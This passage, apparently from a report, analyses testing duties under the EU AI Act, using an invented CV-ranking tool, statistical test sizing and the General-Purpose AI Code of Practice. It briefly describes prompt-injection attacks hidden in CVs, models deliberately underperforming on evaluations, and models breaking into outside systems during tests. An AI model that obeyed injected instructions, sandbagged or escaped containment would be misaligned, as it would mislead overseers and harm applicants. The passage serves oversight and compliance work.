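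A rejection is also difficult to reverse once somebody else has the job. The safest design is to run the tool while recruiters decide without seeing its ranking, and to compare the ranking with their decisions afterwards. This shows how the tool handles real files and a real database, but not how recruiters react to the ranking. Alternatively, recruiters could use the tool while a second recruiter checks every rejection before it goes out. That would reveal over-reliance but require a lot of extra work.

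Real-world testing covers only the intended purpose, so the company probably couldn't get approval for a trial in which employers deliberately let their email programs reject applicants. But if recruiters in an approved trial start skipping the review on their own, the company can record it, and this may be the best evidence of misuse it will get before release.

This year's amendments, as published on EUR-Lex, open Article 60 to regulated products such as medical devices. They also add a separate route, *Article 60a*, for vehicles, aircraft and other products whose own sectoral laws will take over the AI Act's requirements. Member states may allow real-world tests of these products if they first adopt a framework and notify the Commission. The provider must agree a testing plan with the authority. Article 60a keeps most of Article 60's conditions but drops the one requiring reversible outputs,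 presumably because some outputs, such as a car's braking, cannot be undone. Member states must still ensure a high level of protection, so a framework will need another safeguard, such as a driver who can intervene.

### Regulatory sandboxes

A provider that wants an authority's help can apply to a regulatory sandbox, where it develops and tests a system under supervision for a limited time. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first such sandbox in 2016, modelled on clinical trials. Under the AI Act, the provider and the authority agree on a sandbox plan, which can include tests in real-world conditions. Since the amendments, the real-world testing plan forms part of the sandbox plan. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that this change is meant to simplify the procedure.

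A sandbox could help with the hardest questions about the ranking tool, such as whether silent testing is enough or how to ask applicants for consent. The authority won't fine participants under the Act for infringements in the sandbox if they follow the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, but they remain liable for damage to others. The provider receives a report at the end, which it can use in its conformity assessment.

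Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, doubts that many providers will find regulatory sandboxes attractive. Taking part is voluntary, the authority can't relax the legal requirements, and the provider leaves without a presumption of conformity, which it could get by following a harmonised standard. The provider may also worry about showing confidential material to its future supervisor. Ahern also fears that national sandboxes will interpret the Act differently and that companies will choose the most lenient one. Experience from finance offers limited guidance because there has been little research into whether sandboxes work. Sandboxes also take so much staff time that they help only a few companies.

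The missing standards strengthen the case for a sandbox for now, because companies can't yet gain a presumption of conformity by following standards either. But the amendments moved the deadline for national sandboxes from August 2026 to 2 August 2027, only four months before the duties for hiring tools begin. A company that started a six-month trial that day would finish in February 2028, two months too late to use the full results for a product launched when the duties begin. Unless its country opens a sandbox early, the company would do better to apply for a trial under Article 60, which is already possible.

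The AI Office may also set up a sandbox at EU level, with priority for smaller companies. This sandbox covers only systems the Office supervises, so the software company, which licenses its model from someone else, will normally have to apply to a national sandbox.

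## How much testing is enough?

Article 9(8) requires providers to test against "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance, and Article 9(5) requires the remaining risk to be acceptable. Neither paragraph gives a number or names anyone to judge what is acceptable. The draft CEN-CENELEC standard on risk management requires providers to set objective criteria but lets them decide what level of risk is acceptable. The company behind the ranking tool therefore has to decide how often the tool may fail and how many tests it must run to show that the tool stays within that limit.

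### How much risk is acceptable?

Lawyers disagree about how much testing is enough, and an example with invented figures shows where they differ. Employers load 20,000 Polish CVs a year into the tool, which doesn't support Polish. A language check should stop these CVs and send them to a recruiter, but it misses 1% of them, so the tool ranks 200 CVs that it can't assess reliably. Twenty of these applicants would otherwise have got an interview. The company could add a second check, and could also add a rule that stops any CV containing a Polish word.

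| Design | Polish CVs missed per year | Interviews lost per year | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current check | 200 | 20 | None |
| Second check added | 40 | 4 | €30,000 a year |
| Second check and Polish-word rule | Almost none | Almost none | €30,000, plus 50,000 English CVs that recruiters must read because they mention a Polish street or university |

Article 9(5)(a) requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as "technically feasible". Read literally, this means a provider must add every technically feasible design measure that reduces a risk, whatever it costs. EU medical-device law once had a similarly strict rule. According to Fraser and Bello y Villarino, the certifiers' industry group reported uncertainty about when manufacturers could stop reducing risks, and some consultants advised clients to put their economic analysis in a separate document. The AI Act probably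 isn't that strict, because Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" reduce and calls for "appropriate and targeted" measures.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino, writing about the 2021 proposal, prefer a test based on negligence law. It weighs the likelihood and severity of harm against the burden of a precaution, including any loss of usefulness. A speed limit of 5 km/h would prevent many accidents but make cars nearly useless. One version of the test that they favour excuses a provider only from precautions whose burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Under that version, the company would have to add the second check, which saves 16 interviews for €30,000, or less than €1,900 each. It could probably leave out the Polish-word rule, which at five minutes per CV would take recruiters over 4,000 hours to save four interviews.

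This approach has less support in the final Act than in the European Parliament's draft. Parliament wanted the remaining risk to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable" and wanted providers to weigh their measures against the system's benefits, but neither phrase is in the final Act. The approach also creates a conflict of interest, since the company would be weighing its own costs against harm to applicants. Fraser and Bello y Villarino acknowledge this and want regulators and affected groups to have a say.

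Teichmann also accepts a limit based on disproportionate burden, but ties it to the state of the art. In one example, an AI system that balances an electricity grid could still cause an outage under a very rare condition. If providers of similar systems have solved the problem, this provider must solve it too. If nobody knows how to solve it, the risk may be acceptable until someone finds a solution. For the ranking tool, missing 1% of Polish CVs would be too much if competitors missed only 0.2%, and the acceptable rate would fall as language checks improved.

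This yardstick lets an industry set itself a low standard. CEN-CENELEC define the state of the art as generally accepted good practice, which need not include the latest research. If no maker of hiring tools considered Polish CVs, ignoring them might look like good practice. Fraser and Bello y Villarino point out that Google announced in 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted, for fear of losing out to OpenAI. Teichmann's answer is that a system shouldn't go on sale if its risk remains unacceptable even with state-of-the-art measures, and that systematic discrimination would probably be unacceptable.

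The applicants in this case lose out because they wrote in Polish, and some scholars object to any weighing of costs when rights are at stake. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) calls acceptable residual risk "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights". *Real World Cases of Annex III AI Act applications that posed risks* (MacLaren, Ceross and colleagues, 2024) defines harm as an interference with a fundamental right. That definition arguably covers all 40 applicants whose CVs the second check misses, not just the four who lose an interview.

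Taken strictly, the objection would require a failure rate of zero, which no test can demonstrate. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) reply in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that the Act itself balances rights against other aims, for example by banning emotion recognition at work but allowing it for medical or safety reasons. They argue for putting severity first when assessing risk. They also warn of "risk hacking", in which providers left to choose their own method make their risks look smaller than they are.

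The objection is still right that an average can hide who bears the failures. The company should set a separate limit for each group that the tool might disadvantage, so that good results for one group can't offset bad results for another. An annex to the draft standard has a section on setting criteria for interference with fundamental rights, but the annex is only informative.

### How many tests without a failure?

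The example assumed that the company knew its check missed 1% of Polish CVs. In practice, the company has to find this out by testing, and it first has to decide what the percentage refers to. Gasiola and colleagues point out that even a 40% chance of rain is ambiguous until somebody defines the event. A check that misses 1% of Polish CVs will miss at least one CV in 18% of batches that contain 20 of them (1 − 0.99²⁰), so the same tool's failure rate could be reported as either 1% or 18%.

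Suppose the company tests the check on *n* Polish CVs and it stops every one. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

At 95% confidence, it takes 299 tests without a failure to support a failure rate below 1%, and 2,995 to support one below 0.1%. The 95% means that a tool with a failure rate of 1% or more would get through 299 tests without a failure at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that a tool that passes has a 95% chance of having a failure rate below 1%.

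Good tools often fail such a test too. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates that a tool with a failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, has only a 22% chance of completing the test without a failure. A company that insists on no failures will therefore reject many acceptable versions, or be tempted to repeat the test until it gets a pass.

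Testing alone can't practically show that a failure rate is very low. According to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), supporting a failure rate of one in a billion would take about three billion clean runs. The same paper describes reducing the number of tests by proving that most cases can't fail and testing only the rest. Suppose a simple rule stops every CV with a Polish section heading, the company has verified the code, and 90% of Polish CVs have such a heading. To keep the overall failure rate below 0.1%, the company needs a rate below 1% among the remaining 10%. That takes 299 tests instead of 2,995.

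The 95% is only a convention. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) instead bases the required strength of evidence on how bad a mistake would be. Under this method, a regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and initially thinks the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, would need at least 915 clean tests if the harm rate in question is 1%, and 9,204 if it is 0.1%. The method makes the reasoning visible, but someone still has to decide how much worse an unsafe release is than a delay.

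Testing for several misuses raises the required number of tests again. If the company tests eight misuses separately, each at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one bound is wrong can reach 34% (1 − 0.95⁸). *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) stresses the need to allow for this when many kinds of failure are possible. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by eight, which raises the requirement for a 1% limit from 299 clean tests per misuse to 505.

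### When a test finds failures

A failure doesn't have to end the test, but it makes the bound looser. One failure in 299 tests gives an upper bound of about 1.6%. To support a rate below 1% despite some failures, the company needs more tests:

| Failures | Tests needed for a rate below 1%, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

These figures come from the Clopper–Pearson method, which is exact for independent tests. A looser limit and lower confidence require far fewer tests. *CORE-RL* (2026), a study of software that learns by trial and error, reports that showing a failure rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 tests if none fail, 77 if one fails and 105 if two fail.

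The company should fix the number of tests and permitted failures before testing starts. Suppose it plans 299 tests, finds one failure and then adds 174 more tests to reach 473. A tool with a true failure rate of 1% would pass this procedure about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, and further extensions would raise the figure again. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* uses bounds that remain valid whenever the tester stops, but these bounds are wider.

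Repairs cause a similar problem. If the company corrects the check and reruns the CV that the check missed, it learns only that the repair works for that CV. To estimate the new failure rate, it needs to test CVs that its engineers didn't use for the repair.

Finding no failures doesn't show that failures are impossible either. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that when harmful outputs are rare, the lower bound on their probability is often zero. After 299 tests without a failure, the company can't tell whether the check never fails or misses one CV in 200.

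### Many attempts at a small chance

If a hidden instruction in a CV works 0.5% of the time, 200 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). The attempts could come from 200 applicants or from one applicant who submits many versions.

To keep the chance of any success in 200 attempts below 5%, the company would need a success rate below about 0.026% per attempt. Showing this would take roughly 11,700 tests with no successes. Limiting how many applications one person can submit would often be cheaper, although it wouldn't stop 200 different people from trying once each.

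### Why the figures can mislead

The formulas assume that test cases are independent, but often they aren't. Suppose the company makes 300 cases by taking 30 Polish CVs and creating ten versions of each with different names and dates. If the check handles all ten versions of a CV alike, the 300 cases contain no more information than 30. With no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is then 9.5% rather than 1%.

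Most test sets fall in between. Statisticians often estimate the effective number of cases as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), where *m* is the number of versions per CV and *ρ* measures how alike their results are, from 0 to 1. With ten versions and a *ρ* of 0.5, the 300 cases count as about 55, and the bound is around 5%. If no test fails, the company can't estimate *ρ* from the results, so it has to make a cautious assumption or collect more varied CVs.

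The same reasoning applies to how many times to run each case when a language model's answers vary. New cases usually reveal more about the overall failure rate than repeated runs, but repeated runs show whether a particular case is unreliable. Five runs have a 97% chance of catching a failure that occurs half the time. Catching one that occurs 10% of the time with 95% confidence takes 29 runs, which may be worth doing only for the most serious scenarios.

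The formulas don't account for people learning better ways to misuse a system. Suppose the company tries 299 hidden instructions and none works. An applicant then finds a wording that works nine times out of ten and posts it on a forum, where 500 people copy it. The success rate rises from below 1% to 90%, although the tool hasn't changed. For deliberate attacks, a bound on the failure rate therefore applies only to attacks like those the company tried.

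Finally, the test cases may not match real use. Suppose the check misses 0.2% of CVs written entirely in Polish but 10% of those that mix Polish and English. If mixed CVs make up 5% of the test set, the overall rate is about 0.7%, which is within a limit of 1%. If they make up 40% of the Polish CVs that employers load, the real rate is about 4.1%. More tests with the same share of mixed CVs would only make the company more confident in the wrong figure. If the company had thought of mixed CVs, setting a separate limit for them would reveal the problem.

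### From failure rates to harm

A failure rate shows nothing about harm until somebody combines it with exposure (how often the situation arises) and with the consequences of each failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents that act in several steps, where a clean record limits the overall risk only through a model of what failures cost. For two of the ranking tool's misuses, the calculation could look like this, again with invented figures:

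| Misuse | Exposure per year | Failure rate | Harm per failure | Interviews lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer loads Polish CVs | 20,000 CVs | 1% | 0.1 interviews | 20 |
| Email program rejects low scorers before review | 100 vacancies | 100% | 4 interviews | 400 |

The company could test the language check for months without preventing most of the harm. The email program does the same thing every time, so the company hardly needs statistics to test it.

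The result is only as reliable as its least reliable figure. If the number of Polish CVs could be from 10,000 to 40,000, and the tests show only that the failure rate is below 1%, the number of lost interviews is between 0 and 40. Running 2,995 tests without a failure, instead of 299, would lower the upper limit to four. Checking customers' logs might narrow the range with less effort.

Testing can reasonably stop when no plausible result would change the decision. If the true failure rate were 0.5% instead of 1%, the second language check would still save eight interviews a year, at €3,750 each. The company would probably have to add the check at either rate, so it doesn't need to measure the rate more precisely first.

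Adding the 20 to the 400 would hide a difference in severity. The 400 may come from every group of applicants, while the 20 lose their chance because of the language they wrote in. The Act doesn't explain how to combine probability and severity, and Gasiola and colleagues find that the choice of method can change the outcome. Listing the two harms separately, with the more severe one first, shows readers what the company has decided to accept.

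### When a number would be false precision

Some risks have no meaningful rate. For example, a recruiter might word a job description so that older applicants rank lower. The company testing the system can measure how many places they drop when the description asks for a "digital native", but not how many recruiters want to discriminate, and few would admit it in a survey. If the company guessed 2% and multiplied it by the measured drop, the resulting figure would look like a test result but depend mostly on the guess.

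The company would be more honest if it gave a reasoned judgement here. It could write that any recruiter can do this without technical skill, that applicants would almost never notice, and that the harm falls on people because of their age. It could conclude that the risk is unacceptable unless the tool warns recruiters about such wording or removes its effect. An authority or an organisation for older workers could challenge each of these reasons more easily than it could challenge a score of 0.03.

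Describing a misuse as "low risk" in the file without giving reasons is no better than inventing a percentage, and it gives the company just as much room to decide in its own favour. A qualitative judgement also doesn't replace the thresholds in Article 9(8). The company can still limit how many places in the ranking a phrase like "digital native" may move equally qualified older applicants, and test the tool against that limit, even if it doesn't know how many employers will use the phrase.

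## What must developers of general-purpose models test?

The developer of the language model inside the ranking tool doesn't have to show that the model can rank job applicants. But if the model is one of the most capable on the market, the developer has to test whether it poses much larger dangers, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. These duties are in a separate chapter of the AI Act and have applied since August 2025. Developers of models released before then have until August 2027 to comply, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks.

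### Evaluation under Article 55

Article 53 requires all developers of general-purpose models to document them, with some exceptions for open-source models. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, meaning risk that stems from the most advanced capabilities and can spread widely through products built on the model. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

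Article 55(1)(a) requires the developer to evaluate the model using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The developer must also conduct and document adversarial testing, including red-teaming, to identify and reduce systemic risks. Article 9, by contrast, names no testing method for high-risk systems.

Annex XI specifies what the developer must document, but sets no minimum score for the model. For models with systemic risk, the documentation includes the evaluation criteria, metrics and results, and the method for finding the model's limitations. Where applicable, the developer must also describe its adversarial testing and how it adapted the model, for instance through further training.

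Article 55 starts from what a general-purpose model can do and how much harm could follow, because the Act's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse depends on an intended purpose and so doesn't work for such a model. A general-purpose model can write poems, computer code and job advertisements, so it has no single purpose for a user to depart from. A developer can forbid certain uses in its terms, but a request for help with a nerve agent would be just as dangerous if the terms didn't mention it.

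The developer therefore has to consider a wider range of users than the software company does, including criminals anywhere who might use its model. But it can leave out harm that isn't systemic. For example, the software company, not the developer, has to consider a recruiter who rejects 390 applicants unread.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 is only a few lines long, so most developers rely on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, set out what companies that sign it must do about systemic risk. Signatories must always assess four risks:

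- Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- Loss of human control over a model
- Help with large-scale cyberattacks
- Manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

Developers must also look for other systemic risks, considering examples such as major accidents and discrimination. They must complete a full assessment before release and run lighter tests at chosen points during development.

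The evaluations must be "at least state-of-the-art", which the Code's glossary defines as going beyond best practice. The draft standard for high-risk systems uses the same term for generally accepted good practice, so model developers have the stricter duty. Possible methods include question sets, red-teaming, simulations, and experiments that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Signatories must also do some open-ended testing to find behaviour that nobody predicted.

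A test can understate a model's abilities if the testers write poor prompts or the model deliberately underperforms. The Code therefore requires elicitation, drawing out the model's full abilities by, for example, giving it more computing time, better tools or extra training. Appendix 3.2 (in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*) requires testers to be at least as skilled as the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study.

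Testers also have to give the model several tries, because a real attacker can make several. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight developers' practices with the Code, records weapons-related tests that allowed five tries.

The same appendix covers the model's environment. Testers must give the model tools and supporting software like those it is expected to have in use. These include integrations that the developer plans or is considering, as well as those that others already use with similar models, if the developer knows of them and can't rule out the same use of its own model. For example, a developer that intends to sell only a chatbot, but knows that customers turn rival chatbots into agents with access to email and a web browser, would have to test its model with such tools. This is the closest the Code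 comes to a rule on foreseeable misuse, and it is more specific than anything in Article 9.

If a developer relies on safeguards to make a risk acceptable, it must test them under attack. It must also estimate how likely they are to become less effective, for example because somebody publishes a new attack.

### The decision to release a model

Signatories define measurable risk tiers, mainly in terms of capabilities. For cyberattacks, one tier might cover models that can explain published attacks, and the next might cover models that can find new weaknesses without help. At least one tier must lie beyond what the model can do now. The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a safety margin for errors in its tests, and may proceed only if it is.

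Like the provider of a high-risk system, the developer sets its own limits, but it must justify them in a report to the AI Office before release. The software company, by contrast, keeps its test results on file until an authority asks for them. The developer's report must contain all the evaluation results needed to understand the systemic risks, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

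Five samples are enough to show an official what a test looked like, but too few to confirm its score. If the grader misjudged 5% of the answers, five samples would include at least one misjudged answer only 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). The AI Office can request more samples.

### Outside evaluators

The Code also requires outside evaluators to test the model, which Article 9 doesn't require for high-risk systems. The evaluators must be independent of the developer in their finances, operations and management. The developer must give them adequate access to the model, including, as appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards. It must also give them enough time, and under the Code at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.

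Under one of two exceptions, the developer can do without outside evaluators if it searched early and found nobody qualified, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is practical while qualified evaluators are scarce, but a developer could also benefit from a half-hearted search.

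The second exception covers models that are no riskier than one the developer has good reason to consider safe. This avoids repeating expensive tests for a smaller version of an existing model. However, the developer may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk. Over a series of releases, these gains could therefore add up to a much more capable model without any external testing, unless the developer keeps comparing each release with the original.

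Signatories must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model after release, and may not retaliate against those who follow the rules. Signatories normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. The ranking tool's provider has no such duties towards researchers who want to test how the tool treats applicants.

### Who has signed, and what it changes

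The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). DeepSeek and Alibaba aren't on the Commission's list either.

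Article 55 imposes the same duties on developers whether or not they sign the Code. A signatory can point to the Code to show that it complies, while a developer that hasn't signed has to convince the Commission that its own approach is adequate. Bertuzzi also reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Signing still gives weaker protection than following a harmonised standard because, under the Code's text, adherence isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

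### What the ranking tool's provider can take over

The software company would save a lot of work if it could rely on the developer's tests. Article 53(1)(b) entitles it to documentation that explains the model's capabilities and limitations and helps it meet its own duties under the Act. The minimum contents, listed in Annex XII, include the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policy, the formats it accepts and how it can interact with other software, but not evaluation results. The company can argue that it needs certain test results to comply with Article 9, and the developer can reply that those results are trade secrets.

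The written agreement under Article 25(4) should give the company more, because it also covers technical access and assistance. However, the Omnibus postponed Article 25, so for hiring tools this duty begins only in December 2027, on the same day the tool itself has to comply. Until then, the company has to rely on Article 53 and whatever it can negotiate. A small customer may get little beyond the public summary of the developer's report, and the Code requires that summary only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

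The table shows how far the developer's results could help.

| Question about the ranking tool | What the developer may know | What the company must still test |
|---|---|---|
| Does it obey instructions hidden in a CV? | Which attacks have worked on the model, and how often | The same attacks through the tool's own upload page, instructions and filters |
| Does it mark down people with career breaks? | Whether the model shows bias in general tasks | Rankings of equally qualified applicants with and without a break |
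| Does it work in French and German? | The model's general scores in each language | Rankings of real French and German CVs |
| Do recruiters skip the review? | Nothing | Recruiters' behaviour with the tool's screen |
| Is a new version of the model safe to use? | What changed, and which old attacks still work | Its own earlier tests, on the new version |

A general-purpose model's test failures are more likely than its passes to recur in a tool built on it, because the tool adds instructions and data connections that the model's developer never saw. Failures are also more likely than passes to recur after a change of model.

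A test result on the right subject may still be for a different product. The developer might have tested its own chatbot, with a filter that the software company doesn't get when it connects to the model directly, or a version that it doesn't sell and that has no safeguards. Before reusing a result, the software company should check the model version, the settings, the safeguards, the kind of input and what counted as a failure. If any of these differs, the company can use the result to help decide what to test, but not in place of testing.

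### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. A regulation that took effect on 10 August governs how it evaluates models and conducts proceedings that may lead to fines, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The regulation covers how developers must give access to their models and how the Commission appoints independent experts.

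The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). They concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, warned that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, citing AFP).

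By then the Commission had a specific reason for concern, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests that summer. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, had said that the first round of requests asked developers about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, including whether their models run in environments they can't break out of.

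In November the Commission asked the two companies for more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. The proceedings could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The Commission says it has so far only asked for information and is still assessing the replies.

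Sources disagree on whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 2(8) exempts testing before release, and in AGORA's copy of the Act this exemption covers models as well as systems. Lawyers whom Constantin mentions think it therefore exempts the tests. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

How well the exemption protects the companies may depend on whether each model was already on the market. If it was, the exemption is a weak defence. The companies have a better case for an unreleased model, since an accidental break-in hardly counts as the real-world testing that the exemption excludes. The Commission's best argument probably rests on Article 55(1)(b), which requires developers to assess systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as its use. Once the model is on the market, the Commission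 could penalise an inadequate assessment without claiming that the Act regulated the test itself.

### Can the Commission check what developers report?

Three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell raised a broader objection in an open letter this autumn, which Uuk summarises. They complain that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about matters such as evaluation results and computing power.

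Under the Act, the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model and have independent experts test it, and under the Code it receives a report before each release. But the developer chooses the tests, the risk tiers and, in most cases, the outside evaluators. When a model fails every weapons test, an official can't tell from the score whether the testers tried hard enough to elicit its capabilities.

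The AI Office's staff shortage makes the criticism more convincing. Pisonero Hernández reported this year, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, that 40 people at the office work on AI safety. In 2025, the Code's lead drafters called for a safety unit of 100. They expected only about 5 to 15 developers to have duties under Article 55, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years unless the Commission raised it or found another way to limit the group.

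### The new ban on sexual images

This month's bans on generating child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images apply to AI systems rather than models, but they matter to the many model developers that run their own image generators. Both bans cover using such a system as well as selling it, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

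An app built to undress people in photographs is illegal whatever filters it has. But for a general image generator, the ban applies if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and its safeguards are inadequate, so the provider has good reason to test for misuse.

The word "reproducible" suggests that a single isolated result isn't enough, but an average failure rate could be misleading. Suppose testers try 50 requests 20 times each. Forty-nine never produce a forbidden image, and one does so in 12 of its 20 tries. The overall failure rate is only 1.2%, yet anyone who learns the wording of that one request can get a forbidden image more than half the time, so the result is reproducible in the ordinary sense. The provider should report the failure rate for the worst request as well as the average.

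These tests are also hard to carry out lawfully. Adult testers can agree to the use of their own photographs in tests for intimate images, but no consent is possible for child abuse material, and producing an image may be a crime even in a test. The provider can instead check whether its filter stops requests for such material before the generator starts, and test separately whether the generator produces sexual images of adults. This leaves some doubt about what would happen if a request got past the filter, which is a reason to use more than one safeguard.

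A developer that publishes a model without an app may fall outside the bans because it hasn't supplied an AI system. If the model carries systemic risk and the developer has signed the Code, it must still consider both kinds of image when it looks for systemic risks. A company that builds an image generator on the model needs its own safeguards, because users may be able to remove those that come with a freely downloadable model.

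## What would a compliance testing programme contain?

The ranking tool's provider has to fit its tests into one programme that it can finish before the tool goes on sale and repeat when the tool changes. The Act requires some parts of the programme, the draft standards propose others, and the rest is good practice. The tool, its test results and its budget are invented, but the numbers are meant to be realistic.

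### Eight steps and their legal basis

| Step | Required by the Act | Proposed in a draft standard | Good practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose statement and system boundary | The intended purpose, and the hardware and software the tool can interact with | Intended purpose as the starting point for finding risks | Recruiters, procedures and customers' own software inside the boundary |
| 2. Scenario register | Evaluation of risks in intended use and foreseeable misuse | A separate step for identifying misuse | An owner and a review date for each scenario |
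| 3. Test plan | Metrics and thresholds defined before testing | A written plan with objectives, means and schedule | Numbers of trials and permitted failures fixed in advance |
| 4. Test environment | Approval, consent and other safeguards for real-world tests | A section on real-world tests | Invented applicants and blocked outside connections |
| 5. Execution | Testing before sale, test logs, and signed and dated reports | Checks that testers follow the plan, and a completion report | Testers who didn't build the feature |
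| 6. Decision rule | A judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable | Objective criteria that cover misuse as well as intended use | Separate limits for groups the tool might disadvantage |
| 7. Mitigation and retest | Design changes first, then controls and information | Risk control after testing | New test cases after every repair |
| 8. Release record | Technical documentation and a declaration of conformity, kept for ten years | Test plan in the risk management file | A list of what nobody tested |

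The second column needs a caveat, because steps 3 and 5 are compulsory for misuse only on the wider reading of Article 9. On the narrow reading, most of the misuse tests would only be good practice.

The purpose statement can be one sentence: the tool ranks applicants for office jobs, using CVs in English, French or German, for a trained recruiter who reviews every application before rejecting anyone. The boundary should include the recruiter and the employer's database and email program, because several of the worst scenarios involve them.

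The register starts with the eight scenarios the company derived earlier from its analysis of who controls what. The company adds two faults in the tool's surroundings: a database that leaves end dates blank and a connection that fails partway through a batch. Tests of the intended purpose, such as checking whether the tool marks down people with career breaks, belong in the same plan but not in the table below.

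To sell the tool on 2 December 2027, the company might sign the plan in March, test from April to June, fix problems over the summer, and retest in September. The tests run a copy of the tool on invented applicants, with outside connections blocked. Since no real applicant can lose a job, even the experiment with recruiters is a simulation and shouldn't need approval under Article 60.

### The test plan

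| Scenario | Method | Metric | Threshold | Trials | Responsible | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email program rejects low scorers before review | Fault test with copies of three email programs | Rejections sent before a recruiter opens the file | None | 20 batches per program | Integration engineer | Withhold scores from other software until the review is complete |
| Recruiters reject applicants unread | Experiment with a deadline | Well-qualified applicants whom recruiters rescue from a low rank | Lower end of the 95% range above 60% | 20 recruiters, 100 planted errors | Usability lead | Redesign the review screen |
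| Employer loads Polish CVs | Scripted test | CVs that the language check misses | Below 1%, at 95% confidence | 773 CVs, at most 3 misses | Test engineer | Improve the check and collect new CVs |
| Employer fills warehouse jobs | Scripted test with disguised job titles | Job descriptions that the tool wrongly accepts | Below 5%, at 95% confidence | 181 descriptions, at most 4 accepted | Test engineer | Extend the block |
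| Recruiter's wording pushes older applicants down | Same applicants, with and without the wording | Older applicants' chance of reaching the top ten, relative to equally qualified younger ones | At least 0.9 | 200 pairs of job descriptions | Fairness lead | Warn the recruiter or make the tool ignore the wording |
| Applicant hides instructions in a CV | Known attacks, then red-teaming | Unqualified applicants in the top ten | None | 299 known attacks, and 4 red-teamers for 5 days | Security lead | Strip hidden text and keep the attack for later tests |
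| Manager uses the tool for promotions | Managers read the instructions and sort ten uses into allowed and forbidden | Managers who recognise promotion as forbidden | At least 27 of 30 | 30 managers | Product manager | Rewrite the instructions and add a notice on screen |
| Recruiter reuses an old ranking | Scripted test | Old rankings that open for a new post | None | 50 attempts | Test engineer | Make rankings expire |
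| Database leaves end dates blank | Same files, with and without dates | Changes in the top ten beyond normal variation | Fewer than one name on average | 100 batches, 5 runs each | Data engineer | Stop the batch and alert the recruiter |
| Connection fails partway | Fault injection | Incomplete rankings that appear on screen | None | 50 interruptions | Integration engineer | Show no ranking until every file has arrived |

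The number of trials in each test depends on the kind of failure. An email program is predictable, so 20 batches are plenty. The Polish CV test uses 773 trials and permits three misses. A check that misses only 0.3% of CVs has about an 80% chance of passing it, compared with 41% if the test used 299 trials and permitted no misses.

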